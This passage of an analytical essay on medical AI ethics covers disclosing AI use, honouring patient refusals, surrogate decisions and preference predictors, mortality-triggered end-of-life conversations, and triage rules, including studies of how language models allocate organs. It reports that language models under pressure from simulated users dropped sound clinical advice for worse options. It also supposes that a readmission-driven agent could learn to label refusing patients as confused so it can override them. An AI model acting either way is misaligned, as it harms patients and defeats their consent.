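Rodriguez's argument depends partly on whether knowing about AI would change what patients decide. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. They also observe that doctors seldom discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers, even though these also affect treatment. But wanting to know something does not make it material to a decision. The man, for example, may be curious about how the hospital picked him and still refuse the nurse for the same reason as before. Cohen suggested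 a more direct test: giving people the same recommendation with and without a mention of AI and comparing how many accept it.

### The case against a duty to disclose

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that clinicians do nothing wrong by not telling patients about AI that supports clinical decisions. He rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose.

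The argument from risk is that patients should be able to decide whether to accept the risk that AI will fail in new settings or treat some groups worse. Hatherley replies that if the risks are serious, the hospital should fix the system, restrict it or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risks shifts responsibility to the people least able to judge those risks. Hatherley also sees a double standard, since nobody requires doctors to disclose the risk of their own biases.

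The argument from rights is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they cannot exercise unless they know it is being used. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm base this right on a more general right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a fear that AI will come to control important institutions. Hatherley considers the general right implausibly broad, because it would also let patients refuse any other practice they have rational concerns about, including managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs. Hatherley also rejects the claims that AI use is material to patients' decisions and that not disclosing it undermines their autonomy.

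Hatherley's practical worry is that hospitals and developers would deflect complaints about a bad system by pointing out that they had told the patient about it. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that consent cannot excuse using a tool the doctor has reason to think is faulty. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article on pregnancy care, argues that clinicians should tell patients when they rely on AI that probably encodes racial inequities. Disclosure could help a patient who wants a second opinion now, but the hospital would still have to fix or withdraw the tool.

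The objection about responsibility is convincing for software that advises a clinician, the only kind Hatherley's argument covers. It does not justify failing to tell the man about the outreach agent, because he is talking to it directly. If he thinks a nurse reads his replies, he may write that his chest feels tight and then wait for her to ring. For his safety, he needs to know that he is writing to software and how soon a person will see his message.

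### What patients and doctors told the surveys

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about using AI in their care. The share who thought providers should tell them was 81% for both analysing scans and making a diagnosis, 64% for ordering refills and 56% for scheduling. Of those surveyed, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say. Only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, while 46% were not sure.

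The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI in their practices. The association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) shows that this figure combines the 72% who use at least one kind of AI tool with another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, which patients do not see, so the doctors' 72% and the patients' 16% can both be accurate.

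The association also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory steps by how much they would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules ranked first, and new requirements on patient consent and on disclosure ranked last. This does not mean that doctors oppose telling patients, because the association asked which rules would make them readier to use AI, not what providers should tell patients, as Pew had asked the public. A doctor who already tells every patient might rank a disclosure rule last, because it would not make the tool more accurate or protect her from a lawsuit.

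### The target and the operator's interest

Pew asked about whether providers use AI and for which tasks. Patients may find it more useful to know what the AI is meant to improve and who gains from it. If the man is told, "Medicare may pay us less if too many of our patients come back within 30 days, and this program is meant to prevent that," he has a reason to ask how the visits would help him. Telling him only that "a computer program wrote this message" would not help him judge whether he needs a nurse.

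The law also supports a duty to disclose interests more firmly than a duty to disclose AI. In *Moore v. Regents of California*, a doctor removed a patient's spleen without mentioning a plan to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that physicians must disclose personal research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect their judgment. The American Medical Association adopted an ethical opinion requiring doctors to disclose financial incentives that may limit the care they offer, but Cohen found that only a few courts had allowed claims based on such incentives.

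Cohen considered mixed motives a harder case, such as when a hospital chooses a system because it both improves care and saves money. The outreach agent is one example. If the man hears only about the payment rule, he may suspect a trick and turn down something useful, so the agent should explain both the hospital's interest and the benefit to him. An institution's interest matters most when it conflicts with the patient's, as when an insurer's agent recommends leaving a nursing home early. The patient should then hear about that interest before anything else.

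### Asking and recording the answer

The agent should ask about the visits separately and make "no" as easy to say as "yes". A question such as "Would you like to join our recovery programme?" may combine the nurse visits, daily messages and permission to call his daughter, when he might want only one of them. A better question is "Would you like a nurse to visit you at home next week? If not, your clinic appointment stays as it is."

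Suppose he answers that he doesn't want people coming round. The agent may check whether he has misunderstood something. If he thinks each visit will cost him $100 when visits are free, it should correct him once. It may also ask whether he would prefer a weekly phone call. It should not respond to his reason with a long list of claims, a tactic that helps make AI persuasive.

The record has to show what the patient refused, what he knew and what he accepted instead. For example, it could read: "On 4 March, declined home nurse visits after hearing their purpose and the alternatives. Accepts one phone call a week. Do not offer visits again unless he asks or a clinician finds that his condition has changed." Writing "non-compliant" would judge him without recording his decision. If the software has no code for a refusal, the agent may log the call as "no answer", and the system will call him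 again the next day. The refusal must also reach the nursing agency and any other company that contacts him for the hospital, or each will ask him again.

A "yes" has limits too. Agreement to three visits does not cover a fourth, and he can withdraw it after the first.

### Acting on the refusal

Once the man has refused, the agent should cancel any provisional booking and send no more messages about visits. A common failure is that a refusal only leads to another call. For example, the agent tries again on Thursday, a supervisor rings on Friday, and his daughter gets a message on Saturday. Every call may be polite, but he learns that they will stop only if he agrees.

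Before it starts contacting patients, the hospital should decide what would justify offering a patient something he has already refused. Good reasons include a request from the patient, a new symptom or test result, and another admission. A higher risk score is not enough unless a clinician can tell the patient what has changed in his health. On day 9 the man reports that he has gained three kilograms in four days, which may mean fluid is building up. A nurse phones, explains the danger and offers a visit or a same-day clinic appointment. He chooses the clinic, and his refusal of home visits still stands.

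If he returns to hospital on day 20, he will count as a failure under the readmission target, even if he received good information and made his own choice. If a hospital judges the agent only by readmissions, every refusal the agent respects will count against it. The hospital should also count how often the agent repeats a refused offer without one of the agreed reasons for doing so, and treat each instance as a fault to correct.

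### A veto is not an entitlement

The man can veto what others do to his body, in his home and with his information, but he is not entitled to whatever he would like instead. If he asks his cardiologist to ring him every evening, the hospital may refuse because other patients need the cardiologist's time. A doctor may also decline to prescribe a drug that would not help him, even if he insists.

The hospital must not punish the patient for refusing, for example by cancelling his clinic appointment. But refusing can have practical consequences. If only a nurse can install a heart monitor in his home, refusing all visits means going without the monitor, and the agent should tell him so before he decides.

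Whether a patient can refuse the AI depends on what it does. He can decline to talk to an AI agent, and the hospital should give him a phone number that a person answers, even if the wait is longer. He has a much weaker claim to have the hospital turn off automatic sepsis alerts, since that could endanger other patients. Utah's draft law would forbid hospitals from making payment or coverage conditional on anyone's use of a clinical AI tool. That would protect a patient from losing coverage for refusing a chatbot, but it would not entitle him to a doctor who uses no software.

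### Emergencies, incapacity and public health orders

The law allows some treatment without the patient's consent. In an emergency, clinicians may treat someone who lacks the capacity to decide, provided that waiting would risk death or serious harm and they know of no valid refusal. When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate's consent or another lawful process replaces the patient's own. Public health law lets authorized officials restrict some people to protect others, for example by isolating a person with infectious tuberculosis who will not stay at home. The person restricted usually has a right to challenge the order.

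A system should not invoke any of these exceptions by itself. A 40% risk of readmission is not an emergency, and an odd text message does not establish incapacity. Someone has to examine the patient or speak to him, and only an official with the legal power to do so can issue a public health order. An agent trained to reduce readmissions may also learn to find exceptions where none exist. For example, if a finding of "possible confusion" allows it to book a visit through the daughter, it may learn to find confusion in patients who say no. A clinician can make the same mistake, but the patient can question her and a colleague can overrule her before she repeats it with hundreds of others.

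The agent can still raise an alarm. If the man writes that he cannot breathe, it should immediately alert a nurse and tell him to call an ambulance. If he says he does not want an ambulance, a clinician should speak to him at once to find out whether he understands the danger and can still decide.

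## Patients who cannot decide, and planning before that point

Suppose the clinician who speaks to the man with heart failure finds that he does not know where he is and cannot follow what she says about the ambulance. He lacks capacity for this decision, and his earlier refusal of home visits does not settle it, so someone else has to decide for him.

### Who decides, and on what basis

If a patient wrote an advance directive, also called a living will, while they had capacity, the clinician should follow it. Without one, the patient's relatives or legal representative have to work out what the patient would have wanted. If an emergency leaves no time for that, the doctors act in the patient's best interests. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, sets out this order. Most people never write a directive, and existing directives often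 do not cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments.

The decision therefore often falls to a surrogate. In many parts of the world, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, a surrogate must choose what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances if he had capacity, even if she prefers another option or thinks it best. Ethicists call this substituted judgment. If the man's daughter would never accept a ventilator herself but knows that he would try one for a week, she should agree to the week's trial.

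A patient's values can differ from what he would have said. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give the example of someone who would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. They think a surrogate should follow his deeper values and allow the treatment. This exception has to stay narrow, because a hospital could describe almost any unwelcome refusal as fear. It also does not permit anyone to override a directive that clearly refuses the treatment.

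### Disagreement is not evidence of incapacity

A clinical AI system must not start a capacity assessment just because a patient rejected its recommendation. The patient may care about different things or know something that is missing from the record, or the system may be wrong. If refusal counted as a sign of incapacity, patients who refused would lose the right to do so.

Confused patients sometimes refuse care, so a model trained on past records may use refusal to predict a finding of incapacity. But those records also reflect whom clinicians chose to assess. If they mostly assess patients who refuse, patients who agree without understanding will rarely be recorded as lacking capacity. A man who accepts a nurse's visit because he thinks he is still on the ward needs an assessment as much as one who declines for the same reason. A system should therefore raise a concern only for signs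 that do not depend on whether the patient agrees, such as losing track of the conversation. The hospital can check this by changing "yes" to "no" in test conversations and comparing how often the system reports possible confusion.

### How often surrogates are right

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who still have capacity and ask which treatments they would want. They separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies in 2006, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

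*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which understates their accuracy if chance means a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. But a person can do better than a coin toss without knowing anything about the patient. If 70% of people would refuse a particular treatment, someone who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time, but wrong about everyone who would have wanted the treatment.

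The same article also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a daughter who remembers her father's words perfectly may still get his present wishes wrong. Deciding for a patient can also harm the surrogate. On the GeriPal podcast, a researcher cited data suggesting that a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards, sometimes for years.

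If a daughter asks a language model for help with her father's care, it may follow her wishes instead of his. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) had simulated users press models for a clinically worse option for up to five turns. In 112 cases about older adults, the user was either the patient or the patient's adult child. Good advice turned bad in a larger share of cases under pressure than in neutral conversations. The increase was 35.4 percentage points when the user was the patient and 33.4 when the user was the child, which is no clear difference.

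A patient who is able to decide may choose a clinically worse option for himself, but his daughter may not choose it for him just because she prefers it, so a model advising her should find out what he would want. In simulated conversations where a patient's son or daughter pressed for the worse option, language models asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where their advice first went wrong. In conversations where the advice stayed sound, they did so in 17.5% of final replies. Another language model judged the replies, and the simulations do not measure how often this happens to real families.

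### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Preference predictors are meant to improve on surrogates' guesses. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal for one in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various illnesses. When a patient lost capacity, a statistical model would compare him with the people surveyed and estimate, for example, a 72% chance that he would refuse dialysis.

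Critics replied that a patient's age and religion may correlate with his choice but are not his reasons for it. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and interviews. It could also cite its evidence. In one of their examples, the model predicts that a man called John would not want to be kept alive if he could not communicate with his family, and it cites a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. His family could read the email and decide how much weight to give it.

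By April 2026 the team had not finished building and formally testing a detailed prototype. The nearest published test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), used survey answers rather than personal writing. It applied several methods to data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. Earp and colleagues report that the accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as that of human surrogates.

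They also cite an 85% figure that is easy to misread. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and had language models answer a general social survey as each of them would. The models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, a model at that level gets 68% of her answers right. The survey was about social attitudes, not medical treatment.

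The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns from their choices in medical scenarios. This is encouraging, but the prototype is designed to help people think through their own decisions. Its agreement with people who can still correct it is weaker evidence of how well it would predict the choices of patients who can't.

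### Prediction, consent and the operator's interest

Even if a model predicts with 95% confidence that the man would accept dialysis, its prediction is not his consent. Neither is his daughter's guess, so this is an objection to letting the model decide, but not to showing her its prediction. Earp and colleagues want surrogates and clinicians to remain responsible, and would make the tool optional. They also welcome two commentators' suggestion that the model could draft an advance directive while the patient has capacity. If he corrects and approves the draft, it records his own decision.

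*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if good evidence of the patient's wishes exists, the family can use it directly, and if none exists, the personalized version has little to base a prediction on. The argument leaves out cases where the evidence exists but is scattered through thousands of messages that no relative could read overnight. The model may then be most useful for searching those messages, and the family may not need its percentage estimate.

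Some critics also fear that relatives who disagree with a prediction given as a percentage will feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a disagreement may show that a surrogate is following her own needs. They add that a family may choose not to consult the tool. The family has to make that choice before seeing the prediction, because relatives cannot easily ignore it afterward.

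The operator's interest in cheaper care could also affect the prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records reflect the institution's perspective and often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. Suppose a nursing home asks a resident every few months to sign a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to try to restart her heart. She refuses five times and then signs. If the record contains only the signature, a model trained on it will learn to predict that she and people like her want less treatment. The operator can also decide what the screen shows when the model's confidence is only 55%.

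Earp and colleagues propose running the model on local computers and asking for consent to each type of data. Those measures protect privacy, but a local model trained on the nursing home's records would still learn from the signature and not from the refusals. It would help more if the patient chose the material herself, an organization with no stake in the cost of her care ran the model, and her surrogate could see the passages used for each prediction. The objection is based on how institutions create records, not on tests of a working predictor, so the size of the effect is unknown.

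### Using predicted deaths to prompt conversations

Surrogates would have to guess less often if doctors asked patients about their wishes in time. Doctors often wait too long, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an algorithm could prompt them to ask earlier. The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. It aimed to increase serious-illness conversations, structured discussions of what a patient understands about her prognosis and what matters most to her.

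Every week the algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received an email that compared their number of conversations with their colleagues' and listed up to six patients with a risk of at least 10%. Clinicians also got a text message on the morning of each listed patient's appointment, unless they had opted out. Groups of clinics started using the prompts at different, randomly chosen times, so the researchers could compare clinics with and without them. The share of high-risk patients' appointments that led to a conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%.

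In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed 20,506 patients over 40 weeks and found that the increase in these conversations lasted, with the rate rising from 3.4% to 13.5%. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Admissions to intensive care, deaths in hospital and enrolment in hospice, which provides comfort care near the end of life, did not change significantly.

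The fall in late treatment is less certain than the rise in conversations. Only 24 patients in the comparison group received late treatment, and among patients the algorithm flagged, the fall from 8.3% to 7.2% was not statistically significant. The researchers did not measure whether patients felt better or received the care they wanted. About 65% of flagged patients were still alive when follow-up ended, so a doctor who opened the conversation by telling a flagged patient that she was dying would usually have been wrong.

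Further prompts added little in a second Pennsylvania trial, reported in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024). The trial kept the text messages for everyone and randomly added comparisons for clinicians, a short questionnaire for patients, or both. Among 4,450 high-risk patients, 14.1% had a recorded conversation when both were added, compared with 11.2% when neither was. Neither palliative care referrals nor aggressive treatment near death changed significantly. Of the patients who answered the questionnaire, 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer, so for many patients a good conversation will end in a plan for more treatment.

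### Could the same prompt push patients towards hospice?

Whether a hospital gains from such a push depends on how its measure counts deaths. *One Example of Healthcare Misinformation* (2023) explains that if a patient moves to hospice care and then dies in the same hospital bed, her death does not count in the hospital's inpatient figures. Do-not-resuscitate orders may have the opposite effect on a different measure. *Association of Do-Not-Resuscitate Patient Case Mix* (Pollock, Herrin and colleagues, 2020) found that hospitals admitting more patients with such orders had higher 30-day death rates, even after adjustment for risk. But an insurer that pays for hospital stays may save money when residents forgo resuscitation and intensive care.

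Hospice use seems to improve a hospital's statistics only modestly. *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes* found that US hospitals whose patients used more hospice care reported lower death and readmission rates for pneumonia. Moving from the lowest quarter of hospitals by hospice use to the highest would change either rate by at most 5% relative to other hospitals. The study could not show whether those patients had wanted hospice, and some of the difference may reflect care that respected their wishes.

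Hospitals have also been directly accused of applying pressure over end-of-life care, though none of these accusations involves an algorithm. In 2023, 27 doctors and six nurses who worked or had worked at 16 hospitals owned by HCA, a US hospital company, told NBC News that their hospitals pushed end-of-life care to improve performance figures (summarized in KFF Health News' *Doctors Allege HCA Hospitals Push Hospice Care To Lift Mortality Stats*). HCA told Healthcare Dive (2023) that its care is based on physicians' independent judgment of each patient's interests. AAPC reports that a hospice trade body made a more general complaint to Medicare, writing that hospitals were pressing hospices to admit patients with only hours to live, and that hospices that declined risked losing future referrals.

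The closest case to the cancer clinics' prompt is a UnitedHealth programme for nursing-home residents, run by its subsidiary Optum. In a letter to the company, US senators Wyden and Warren (2026) wrote that Optum uses its own assessment of residents' risk of death to inform conversations about advance directives. Staff hold these conversations at least once a quarter, sometimes without a witness. Whistleblowers allege that the company pays bonuses for keeping residents out of hospital. Five current and former nurse practitioners told the Guardian, in an article excerpted by Guts and Growth (2025), that managers pressed them to persuade residents to accept do-not-resuscitate orders, including some residents who had clearly asked for every available treatment.

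According to RISE's *Guardian report exposes UnitedHealth’s secret payments to nursing homes*, UnitedHealth denies this and says the Justice Department reviewed the allegations and declined to pursue them. The senators were still asking how the risk assessment weighs its inputs, and their letter does not show that the assessment changed any resident's decision. But if the senators' account is right, the same company estimates when a resident will die, conducts the conversation and saves money if she chooses less treatment.

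In the Pennsylvania trial, hospice enrolment rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%, which is some evidence that prompting a conversation does not by itself push patients towards hospice. The weekly emails compared clinicians on how many conversations they held, not on what their patients chose. If a hospital used hospice enrolments or signed orders instead, the same emails would reward clinicians for getting a particular answer. A hospital or insurer that uses these prompts should count a conversation as complete even if the patient asks for full treatment, and should not raise the question again next quarter unless her health has changed or she wants to discuss it. It should also record every answer she gives, so that a signature after five refusals does not look like a settled preference.

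## Triage when there is not enough for everyone

Triage is deciding which patients to treat first, or at all. It is needed when, for example, an intensive care unit has two free beds and four patients who want them. Any patient may refuse treatment, and the hospital must respect that refusal, but if all four consent, their consent gives no reason to choose one over another. The hospital needs another reason, and because the patients who lose out never agreed to it, the hospital must be able to state it openly, including to the family of someone it turned away.

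Scarcity also gives a hospital something to gain when a patient refuses intensive care, because her bed can go to somebody else instead of staying empty. Software that ranks patients should therefore have no part in asking them whether they want a bed. A patient may decide to give up her place for someone younger, but the suggestion has to come from her.

### What speaks for each rule

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, distinguish four ideas of fairness that cover most proposals for sharing out scarce treatment: producing the most benefit overall, prioritizing the greatest need, giving equal shares, and making up for disadvantage.

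In a pandemic, maximizing benefit usually means saving the most lives. This rule counts each life equally, and people would have good reason to choose it if they did not know which patient they would be, because it gives them the best average chance of surviving. But it repeatedly passes over people with poor odds of survival, some of whom have poor odds because of poverty or years of bad medical care.

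Under a rule of greatest need, clinicians first treat the patient most likely to die without help. Emergency departments work this way on ordinary days, when the rule only sets the order and everyone is eventually treated. When there are too few beds, clinicians who follow the rule may give them to patients who will die even with treatment.

Equal chances can mean a lottery or first come, first served. With a lottery, nobody has to judge whose life matters more, and there is no score that could be biased. But a lottery doesn't account for the fact that a bed may save one patient and make little difference to another, so its best use may be to break ties. First come, first served favours people who live near the hospital or have a relative with a car.

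Giving priority to the worst off means considering more than the present illness. In one version, a 25-year-old goes before a 75-year-old because she has lived fewer years. In another, the hospital gives extra weight to patients from poor districts. Critics of the first version call it age discrimination. The second relies on a rough measure of disadvantage, since a well-off patient can live in a poor district.

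### Two beds and four patients

Suppose that the hospital knows each patient's chance of survival with and without a bed.

| Patient | Survival with a bed | Survival without a bed | Gain from a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The expected number of extra survivors is the sum of the gains of the two patients who get beds. For the youngest-first rule, suppose also that A and B are in their seventies and C and D are in their twenties.

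| Rule | Who gets the beds | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival with a bed | A and B | 0.70 |
| Largest gain | B and C | 0.80 |
| Greatest need (lowest survival without a bed) | B and D | 0.75 |
| Lottery | Any two | 0.625 on average |
| Youngest first | C and D | 0.55 |

Ranking patients by their chance of survival saves fewer lives here than ranking by gain, because it gives a bed to A, who would probably live without one. The difference is one life for every ten times the hospital faces this choice. Even the rule of greatest need saves more lives than the survival ranking here, although that depends on the numbers. If D's chance with a bed were only 0.1, D would still get a bed under the need rule, and the expected gain would fall to 0.55.

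Ranking patients by gain requires estimating what would happen to each one without a bed, and hospitals have little evidence about that. In normal times they admit nearly everyone as sick as B, so their records show how such patients do in intensive care but rarely how they do without it. This is one reason triage plans tend to rely on scores that predict only survival.

Suppose a biased score puts B's chance of survival with a bed at 0.3 instead of 0.6. B's gain then appears to be 0.2, so the system chooses C and D, and the true gain falls from 0.8 to 0.55. Comparing predictions with results would not reveal the error, because C and D would survive about as often as predicted, and so would patients like B who went without a bed. The error is in B's chance with a bed, which the hospital cannot check while the rule keeps patients like B from getting one. The hospital has to look for such errors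 beforehand, in records from a time when it had beds for everyone.

### An organ-failure score that misranked Black patients

Many US states planned to rank patients in a crisis by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems, and a higher total means a higher expected risk of death. In 2021 Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues checked SOFA against the records of 113,158 Black and white patients treated for sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. It overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of one popular triage plan, this error kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority group.

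Part of the problem was creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Long-term kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, also raises creatinine, even when the patient's kidneys have not recently worsened. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the racial error. A second score that the researchers tested predicted deaths better overall but erred in the same direction.

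The study used patients from ordinary times and did not observe anyone losing a bed, so it shows what the plan would have done rather than what hospitals did. Correcting the racial error would not fix the fault in the survival ranking described above, because SOFA estimates who is likely to die, not whom a bed would help.

### England's frailty score

NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the National Health Service in England, told hospitals in its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (March 2020) to assess all adults for frailty on admission, regardless of age or Covid-19 status. Staff were to use the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill) and depends partly on how much help a person needs in daily life. A flowchart from NICE separated patients who scored below 5 and wanted critical care from those who scored 5 or more. It also included instructions to explore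 patients' wishes and consider their other illnesses, but one branch ended in "Critical care not considered appropriate".

Disability groups quickly objected to the scale. A 30-year-old man with a learning disability may score as frail because he needs help with money, cooking and travel, yet be no less likely to survive pneumonia. On 23 March the National Autistic Society emailed Paul Chrisp, NICE's director of guidelines, to question the use of the scale on "all adults". DSRF UK, a Down's syndrome charity, said that the evidence for the scale came largely from elderly people and that it knew of no study validating the scale for adults with learning disabilities. Lintern (2020) reported in the Independent that NICE had also faced a threat of legal action.

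NICE corrected the guideline on 25 March. According to its change log (NICE, 2020), staff were to use the scale only as part of a wider assessment, and not for younger people or anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism. NICE amended the guideline again on 31 March, and Mencap (2020), a learning disability charity, described the revised rule as excluding everyone under 65 from the scale. In a letter to the health service, NHS England (2020) repeated the correction and a 2019 statement that a learning disability should never be a reason for a do-not-resuscitate order.

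The correction addressed the misuse of the scale but left a second problem. NICE said that admission to critical care should depend on medical benefit, including the patient's chance of recovering to "an outcome that is acceptable to them", which depends partly on the patient's own values. But NICE also said that its guidelines were meant to make the best use of NHS resources, which involves the needs of all patients. A woman who heard that intensive care was "not appropriate" could not tell whether it would not help her or whether someone else had a stronger claim to the bed. She can accept or dispute a judgment about whether treatment would help her, but if the hospital is rationing care, she should be told so.

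Officials drafted an explicit ranking in March 2020, in case the NHS became overwhelmed. It gave patients points for age, frailty and other illnesses. They never published it, but newspapers described it that year and the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry later examined it.

### Civil rights complaints in the United States

The US disputes went to the Office for Civil Rights, the branch of the federal health department that enforces anti-discrimination law. In March 2020 disability groups complained about a 2010 Alabama plan that listed people with severe intellectual disabilities among those who might be poor candidates for a ventilator. The office closed the case in April, after the state abandoned the plan. After a similar complaint, Pennsylvania dropped criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities and required an individual assessment instead. In August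 Utah agreed to stop using long-term life expectancy to allocate scarce treatment.

These cases ended in agreements rather than court judgments, so they show what states were willing to change but not what a judge would have required. The Utah agreement still goes further than the English correction. Even a plan that names no disability can put many disabled people last if it counts the years patients are likely to live after leaving hospital.

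### How language models divide a kidney

A hospital that gave a language model two patient summaries and asked who should get the bed would be using whatever rule the model had picked up in training. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules with people's judgments. Nine models were asked to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, in scenarios that other researchers had already put to human volunteers. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, and all have since been superseded.

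When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less predictable about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most volunteers chose those with more.

People and models differed more when considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people and eight models ranked patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking but sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer in remission. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In other scenarios, the models gave more weight than people did to the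 years a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting.

The models also showed little indecision. Across the first set of scenarios, 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people used it in every kind of scenario and the models almost never did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" made little difference. A hospital that wants to give two patients equal chances should therefore use a random-number generator rather than ask a language model to choose fairly.

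Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, predicted 77% of these people's other decisions after training, up from 58%. It also learned to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips came where the person had made a firm choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 78% of the firm choices. A hospital that wanted to follow public opinion could do about as well with such a tree, which it could print on one page and let people criticize.

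A model's agreement with the majority shows only that its choices match the majority's preferences, including any prejudices, not that it should follow public opinion. The volunteers, for example, were willing to count a patient's drinking against them, but a transplant service might reasonably refuse to. The researchers did not set out to test real allocation policy.

### Rare diseases and who decides

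Zhao and colleagues studied a different kind of scarcity, in which one patient's expensive treatment leaves less for everyone else's care. They gave 11 models 208 vignettes about rare diseases. In each, the model had to choose between two medically defensible actions that served different values, answering with a single letter. The newest model was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the others included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so these results also describe an earlier generation.

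Every model favoured justice over the patient's wishes, the patient's medical good and the avoidance of harm. When one option represented justice, the models chose it 57% (Qwen3-14B) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. They leaned towards justice as equal distribution and gave less weight to need or disadvantage. When a patient's wishes conflicted only with that patient's medical good, the models consistently favoured the patient's wishes.

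The study defined "equal distribution" by whether a very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, takes too large a share of a limited budget. A model that chose equality may only have declined to fund a costly treatment, which would suit an insurer. That choice is little evidence of whether the model would give four patients equal chances at a bed.

The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. In the three GPT models that the researchers analysed for this, the odds of choosing the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did, and the odds of choosing the patient's medical good were 4.2 times as high. For example, if a model chose the patient's wishes in 40% of committee cases, an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean it chose them in 79% of individual cases.

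Some of this variation is reasonable. A patient deciding about her own treatment may put her own wishes first, while a committee with one budget has to consider other patients. The study does not establish that naming a committee caused the change, because the researchers did not run the same case with a different decision-maker. The vignettes with different decision-makers also differed in other ways. Of the 357 answers to cases involving justice in this analysis, 324 concerned a committee and only six concerned an individual. GPT-4.1 wrote all the vignettes, although human reviewers checked them for plausibility.

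A buyer can run a swap test in an afternoon to see whether a model's recommendation depends on who makes the decision, by changing only "the patient must decide" to "the coverage committee must decide". If the recommendation changes, an operator could move the model towards refusing treatment with three words in its instructions. Checking it against a second model would help little, since the choice of model made almost no difference to the results.

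### Limits on a triage system

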